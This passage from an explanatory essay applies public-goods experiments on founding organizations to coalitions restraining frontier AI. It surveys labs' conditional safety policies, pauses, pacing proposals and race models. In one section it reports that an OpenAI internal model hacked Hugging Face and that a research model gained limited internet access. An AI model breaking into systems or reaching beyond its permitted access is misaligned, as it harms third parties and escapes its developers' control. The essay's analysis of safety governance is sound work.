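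An appendix then describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more because of where its competitors stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
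| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

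The second promise comes closest to all-or-nothing founding, because a single careless competitor at the frontier releases Anthropic from it. If four competitors each had an independent 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it 66 percent of the time. With eight, this would fall to 43 percent. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know whether the condition holds, whereas participants in the founding game always know how many have offered to join.

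If every developer adopted the same clause, they could keep their word by all being careful or by all being careless, because in the second case the condition would never hold. The founding game has the same problem when every player plans to vote no.

The first promise differs in that it does not require competitors to do anything. A company that is far ahead can wait without losing its lead, so it gives up less by restraining itself.

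OpenAI starts from the opposite position. It already has safeguards, but a careless rival could give it a reason to weaken them. Its *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development too. But when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than its rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards in response to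 a careless rival, although OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind's condition was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them widely, and warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

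No outside body enforces these clauses. California can fine a large developer for breaking the safety framework that state law requires it to publish, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both met legal requirements with documents separate from the policies that contain these clauses. Anthropic must publish any change to its policy and get its board's approval, but it still issued five versions between February and July 2026.

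### Refusing to go first

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In July 2026, Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a situation in which no lab could risk slowing down alone.

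These statements differ from the rejections in the founding experiments. A lone member of an organization always loses money, so even a selfish player would refuse to be one. The puzzling result was that participants rejected organizations that would have earned them money. An AI developer would be doing the same if it refused a worthwhile agreement among most of its rivals because one of them had stayed out. Developers do not appear to have been offered such an agreement.

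Anthropic's reasoning also goes beyond lost earnings. It argues in its policy that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. In the public goods game, by contrast, every contribution helps the group. If Anthropic is right, restraint by too few companies could do harm, and even a company that cared only about the public would refuse to act alone. The argument is convenient for a company that profits from continuing, and hard to test without a long pause by a leading developer.

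But restraint could become less burdensome as more developers accept it. Anthropic notes that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to protect their models from one another, removing part of the cost of security. In the founding game, extra members likewise share the fee.

### Pauses that did not wait for anyone

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. One of its internal models had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not make its restraint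 conditional on what its rivals did. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

Anthropic did not join in, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the behavior that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI then paused without them. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

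*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Anthropic was not joining a pause already under way, since OpenAI's second pause had ended two months earlier.

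So companies can restrain themselves alone, at least briefly. This is less surprising than their leaders' statements suggest, because a company that pauses to stop its own models from breaking into other people's systems gets much of the benefit itself. Another break-in could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. In the public goods game, by contrast, every point given costs the giver money. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it may have given up somewhat less than usual by pausing.

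Outsiders in the original experiment also gave some of their points, although nothing required them to. A two-week pause is a modest contribution of the same kind, and it is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a limit for years while a rival ignored it.

| Restraint | Does it depend on others? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes, on enough of them | Members, with penalties a country could avoid by leaving |
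| Paris Agreement | Yes, on enough of them | Nobody, beyond reporting duties |
| EU target for 2020 | Not the 20 percent cut, only the offer of 30 | EU law, for the 20 percent |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Yes, on all 44 named countries | Nobody, since it is not in force |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026 | No, but Anthropic could revise it if others did not follow | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's promises to delay, July 2026 | Yes, on all competitors at the frontier, or on Anthropic's lead | Anthropic |
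| OpenAI's safeguards, April 2025 | Partly, since one careless rival could justify weaker ones | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Possibly | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No | Anthropic |

### Proposals for a shared limit

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that no single company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated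 research*. They wanted governments to make an agreement possible, and left open who would join it.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposing a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A limit that preserves the current order would hurt the leader less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up, so the leader's support is weaker evidence of willingness to sacrifice than support from a company further behind.

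Legislators in several US states also wanted the companies to act before governments did. In a September letter described by the California State Senate, they called on the leading labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with independent third parties checking compliance. Outside checks would address a weakness of the companies' own policies, since a promise that depends on what rivals do is of little use to a company that cannot observe them.

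OpenAI made its own proposal on the day Anthropic announced its delay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argued that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

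The governments that wrote the Kyoto Protocol specified how many countries, and which kinds, had to join before any were bound. OpenAI's proposal is not this specific, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI would accept the limits if, say, four of five leading developers did, which is the kind of choice participants faced in the founding experiments.

Amodei's November plan relies more on law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's principles for legislation, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement. A national law would bind every developer in the country, including those that opposed it, so it would solve the free-rider problem among them as sanctions do in the experiments where nobody can escape them. It could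 not bind developers abroad in the same way.

A developer could also start a pause without a founding agreement. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading developer stop its capability research, publicly invite others to follow, and resume if they do not. Its staff would work on safety and products during the pause. The company would risk a limited loss of time, and could define the pause to suit its own teams instead of first negotiating a definition with everyone.

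Irving was replying to the writer Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. One disputed point is whether a company would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. In theory such a promise is safer, because the company gives up nothing if the others refuse. Irving doubts that it is easier in practice, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and companies rarely make large decisions on such evidence.

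## What do the experiments imply for a club that restrains frontier AI?

A restraint club is a group of states or companies that binds itself to limits on frontier AI while others may stay outside. A party might refuse to join because a rival outside the club would overtake it, leaving it worse off than if nobody had held back. It might also refuse to join a club it would gain from, because the outsider would gain more. The founding experiments concern this second reason, since participants voted down organizations that would have increased their own earnings. In an AI race, members of a club that some rivals stay out of might actually end up worse off than with no club at all.

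### Adding a racing loss to the game

The following example adds a racing loss to the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4. The racing loss is the harm each member suffers when an outsider uses the members' restraint to get ahead. It is in addition to any harm the players would suffer if they all raced. The amounts are invented and do not estimate the harm from losing an AI race.

| Racing loss per member | Each of three members earns | Change from no organization | Do players who care only about money accept? |
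|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.33 | +3.33 | Yes |
| 2 | 21.33 | +1.33 | Yes |
| 5 | 18.33 | −1.67 | No |
| 10 | 13.33 | −6.67 | No |

Once the loss exceeds 3.33 points, even purely selfish players refuse a three-member organization, so the threshold size s* rises from three to four. A full organization has no outsider, so its members still earn 31.5 points each. The fourth player knows that the other three will vote against a three-member organization, and should therefore join to earn 31.5 points instead of 20. Selfish players, who don't mind inequality, would then insist that everyone join, as most groups in Amsterdam did.

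The other three players can bring in the fourth by refusing to go ahead only if it prefers the full club to an open race, and a company or government that expects to win the race may not.

A racing loss can lead people to reject the club even when members would still profit from it, because the loss also widens the gap between members and the outsider. At an MPCR of 0.65 and with a loss of 10 points, each of three members is still 8.33 points better off than with no organization. But the loss lowers the inequality aversion (α) needed to reject the organization from 2.66 to about 0.8. In Fehr and Schmidt's rough distribution, this raises the share of people who would reject it from 10 to 40 percent.

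A government's refusal would therefore not show why it refused. One way to find out would be to offer it protection against the racing loss, such as help defending its computer networks, while the outsider kept its advantage. If the government still refused, it would probably be objecting to the unequal gain.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative payoffs for a pause between a leading country and a follower. Each country gets 1.0 if both race, 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other holds back, and 0.6 if it alone holds back. Holding back alone is worse than an open race, so a country that cares only about its own payoff would refuse to do it.

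The founding game has the same feature, since a lone member at an MPCR of 0.4 earns 6 points instead of 20. But with only two parties, a partial club can have only one member, so a two-country model cannot show whether three rivals would accept a club that leaves them better off while a fourth stays out. Most recent models of AI races have two players, so they reveal little about the choice that participants faced in the experiments.

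Anthropic has argued that restraint by too few parties can make the world less safe. Gan's simulation supports this for some limits but not for others. The probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country completes its development. Some other limits on the leader, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, raise the global risk if the follower keeps racing, because they let the follower catch up when both countries have highly capable systems.

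### How much danger makes rivals hold back?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that care only about profit. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed, and if either company's technology gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace in equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria. At high risk, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

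In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for two states that can race toward superintelligence or accept a moratorium. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that each state races whatever the other does if the harm from losing control of the technology is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. If the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, each pauses if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races.

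A founding vote helps most in the middle range, because it binds nobody until everyone has agreed. In Roussel and colleagues' lowest range, both states would be better off pausing, but each would break the agreement if it could, so the club would also need strong enforcement. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk range, both companies earn more by racing, so each would refuse to join a club even if the other joined. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI meets the conditions under which everyone accelerates even though joint restraint would be better, but it acknowledges that the outcome of formal race models depends on their parameters.

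Whether companies stop also depends on how much they trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study companies that can stop for good but suspect that their rival may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. They quote Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that the companies could make such an agreement enforceable.

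People in a laboratory race also react to a rival who takes risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs, each as a company. Safe development moved a company forward one step per round and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the company's risk of losing its earnings if it won or tied. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round if the rival had just made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

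The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis, after their planned hypotheses had failed. Each player also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Still, the results suggest that one careless outsider could put pressure on the members of a partial club even before overtaking them.

### How a negotiation over AI differs from the laboratory

Negotiators would face different conditions from the players in the founding experiments. Some of these differences would make a club easier to found, and others harder.

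| Condition | Founding experiments | Frontier AI | Probable effect on founding a club | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | 4 to 12 | Two leading states, a handful of leading companies | Easier than in the larger groups | Moderate |
| Equality | Equal players in the original game | Very unequal | Harder to agree on duties | Moderate |
| Compliance | Automatic, or always fined | Partly hidden | Harder | Fairly strong |
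| Repeated play | 20 rounds with the same partners | Few attempts, some mistakes permanent | Harder | Weak |
| Communication | None | Frequent | Probably easier | Weak |
| Side payments | None | Possible | Easier | Weak |
| Power over outsiders | None | Control of chips and markets | Easier | Moderate in the laboratory, weak for AI |
| Decision-makers | Individuals, mostly from university subject pools | Governments and boards | Unknown | Very weak |

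Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, which fits the poor results in groups of eight and twelve. But in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that one of their results holds for any number of companies if everyone can see immediately who has stopped. Once the technology is risky enough, the last active company would stop on its own, so the second-to-last can stop safely, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The number of parties may therefore matter less when they can watch one another, as players could in the experiments where they joined in full view.

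Inequality can make an agreement harder to reach but easier to enforce. In the Bonn experiment, players who gained less from an organization often rejected equal duties, and a follower in AI may see a freeze as making the leader's advantage permanent. But a large lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, a follower starting six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, partly because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

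Both experiments and models suggest that hidden development is a serious obstacle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a delay between building a system and revealing it, a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. But in *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can also tempt each company to wait until the other has stopped, which at intermediate levels of trust may prevent both from stopping early. A founding vote avoids this problem because all the parties commit together.

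Gan also estimates that, at the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance within a year is enough to deter a country that compares average payoffs. But as computing power grows during the pause, the estimated time a cheat needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. By month 19, adequate monitoring would cost more than a country gains from the agreement. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the agreement could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

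These dates depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is valuable even if the lead is temporary. In Gan's baseline, a leader that resumed after a three-year pause would still reach the final stage of development first. The dates are less reliable than the general point that an AI agreement may become harder to sustain over time, whereas an organization in the laboratory offered the same gains in every round.

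Negotiators may also have little time to learn, whereas a laboratory group that rejected an organization could try again within minutes. In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. If each attempt at an agreement took a year, rejecting a partial club to put pressure on the outsider would do far more harm than it did in the laboratory. No founding experiment has included a mistake that permanently ends the game, so it is unclear whether that danger would make people more cautious or more eager to race.

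Talking would probably help, since governments could explain their objections and look for better terms. The uniform minimum worked well in Munich after three minutes of negotiation, but every group there negotiated, so the experiment does not show how much the talking helped. Competition law would also limit what rival companies could agree among themselves.

Side payments could bring in a player when persuasion has failed. At an MPCR of 0.4, the fourth player loses 12.5 points by joining the other three, who gain 24.5 points in total. If they paid the fourth player 15 points to join, that player would end with 46.5 points and the others with 26.5 each, so all four would gain. But everyone would then want to be the last to join. Governments would have the same problem if they rewarded whichever country held out longest.

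A club can also make staying outside less profitable. In the same example, the fourth player would join if staying out meant losing more than 12.5 of the 44 points it earns as an outsider. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a club could do this by controlling chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A club that included the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, China and their close allies could deny chips to outsiders.

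Members would still have to agree on who bears the burden of imposing such penalties, which is again the problem of second-order free-riding. Some of the measures MIRI proposes, such as cyberattacks on forbidden projects and seizing or disabling hardware, could also start a conflict. Experiments in which nobody escapes sanctions show that enforcement can work, but outsiders in them cannot retaliate.

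The difference with the least certain effect is who makes the decision. Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one rational player, but point out that a US government also has to win elections, which may favor short-term policies. Leaders might be quicker than students to reject an unequal agreement if their voters resent a free-riding rival, or slower because they have advisers who can calculate what they would lose by refusing.

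Language models are doubtful substitutes for these decision-makers. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, each choosing every round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Llama 3.3 70B chose sanctions 99.6 percent of the time and gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. The early reasoning model o1-mini chose sanctions 28 percent of the time and gave 5.4. But o3-mini on its medium setting always chose sanctions and still gave only 11.1, so accepting sanctions did not guarantee high contributions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the nine configurations had only one run. The game also differed from the founding game, because each group's pot paid only its own members, so nobody could free-ride from outside, and no vote was needed to create the group with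 sanctions. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), newer models played Fernández Domingos and Han's race and chose more extreme strategies than people had.

### Choosing the founders and the rules

The results favor a small number of founders, but only if they include every party that could turn the members' gain into a loss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, starts with the United States and China as the only members of its governing council and keeps the council small so that it can act quickly. A small country could stay outside without doing the members much harm if it had few chips, but not if it was close to the frontier.

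The same distinction could set the threshold for entry into force. Negotiators could name the parties whose participation is essential and also require a minimum share of the world's AI computing power. Counting members alone would give a leading developer and a minor one equal weight. The list of essential parties should be short, because any party on it could keep the agreement from taking effect by refusing to join, as has happened with the nuclear test ban treaty.

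A government can pass a law that removes a company's veto over domestic limits. States can refuse to join a treaty, but once the club has started, its members can make decisions by majority vote. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes consensus and simple majority voting as two ways for participating states to govern a joint project. MIRI's proposal goes further on technical questions by letting an expert body change the computing limits immediately for 30 days unless the council objects. However, giving up the veto can discourage joining. In the Waseda experiment, fewer players offered to join when a majority could bind them.

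Duties should leave each party with a similar gain. For AI, the most obvious way to do this is to let followers keep developing while the leader stops, but this is dangerous because followers would soon catch up, leaving less time to respond to cheating. It would be safer to compensate followers with something that does not advance the frontier. MIRI suggests access to supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, along with technical assistance and help with costs for poorer countries. However, there is little laboratory evidence for compensation, since the Bonn experiment did not test it.

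Members will also want a way out if an outsider starts to overtake them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that an agreement among NATO countries and China require four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long, so members would have time to react if an outsider began building one. MIRI would instead require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large computing clusters, and would still allow action against it afterwards. An easy exit makes it less risky to join a partial club, but it also lets a member use the club's restraint to prepare for a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a useful measure for comparing such terms, namely how much each agreement would improve the first defector's chance of winning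 the race.

When a partial club would benefit its members, they risk losing that benefit by insisting that everyone join. At an MPCR of 0.4, each of three participants gains 3.33 points by going ahead without the fourth and 11.5 points if the fourth joins. If refusing to go ahead leads either to a full club or to no agreement, the three should refuse only if the chance that the fourth joins is above 29 percent. At an MPCR of 0.65, the chance must be above 58 percent because a partial club is worth more. If a racing loss makes the partial club unprofitable, the three lose nothing by insisting.

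Negotiators could require different numbers of participants for different measures. Sharing information about dangerous failures, for example, probably benefits members whatever outsiders do, so a few parties could start with that. A long halt to training might need every leading developer. This arrangement would resemble the European Union's climate offer, which combined a fixed cut with a larger conditional one. The laboratory evidence for such an arrangement is modest, since neither lighter nor self-chosen duties helped the Magdeburg groups much.

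### Can a partial club grow?

The case for starting without everyone is that a partial club can change outsiders' choices. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes binding global coordination as unrealistic for now and recommends starting with domestic measures, bilateral agreements or groups of laboratories. These could give governments and companies practice cooperating before they attempt something larger.

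The founding experiments could hardly have produced such growth, because an organization lasted only one round and could not reward or penalize outsiders. A real club grows only if it makes joining more attractive than staying out. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which nearly every country eventually joined, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI, under which a coalition of democracies would open its markets only to systems that meet verifiable safety standards. Outsiders would still benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, even if a club denied them markets and chips.

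Even countries that are not in the AI race could try to start a coalition. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers do so to deter the development of superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers. The founders have no leading AI programs to stop, so they would give up little and would probably find it easier to agree. But the coalition would achieve little unless it could put enough pressure on the countries that do have such programs.

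Rivals have also worked together against a common danger. MIRI's *The Coalition* cites the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Its examples are all coalitions that formed, so they do not show how often a shared threat fails to unite rivals. They also involved a visible enemy, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

A norm of restraint might spread without penalties. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players were more likely to switch to safe development after their rival had played safe. That is encouraging for a club whose members can show that they are holding back. But players in the experiment were paired, so each could respond directly to a single rival. The effect may be weaker when several outsiders can each wait for another to go first.

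The argument for growth is strongest while a few countries control the supply of chips. MIRI expects the stock outside the club to shrink as older chips wear out and become obsolete, but it concedes that better algorithms and hardware developed outside the club would let a dangerous project use fewer chips. A partial club would therefore have to attract the remaining important outsiders before its control over chips stopped mattering.
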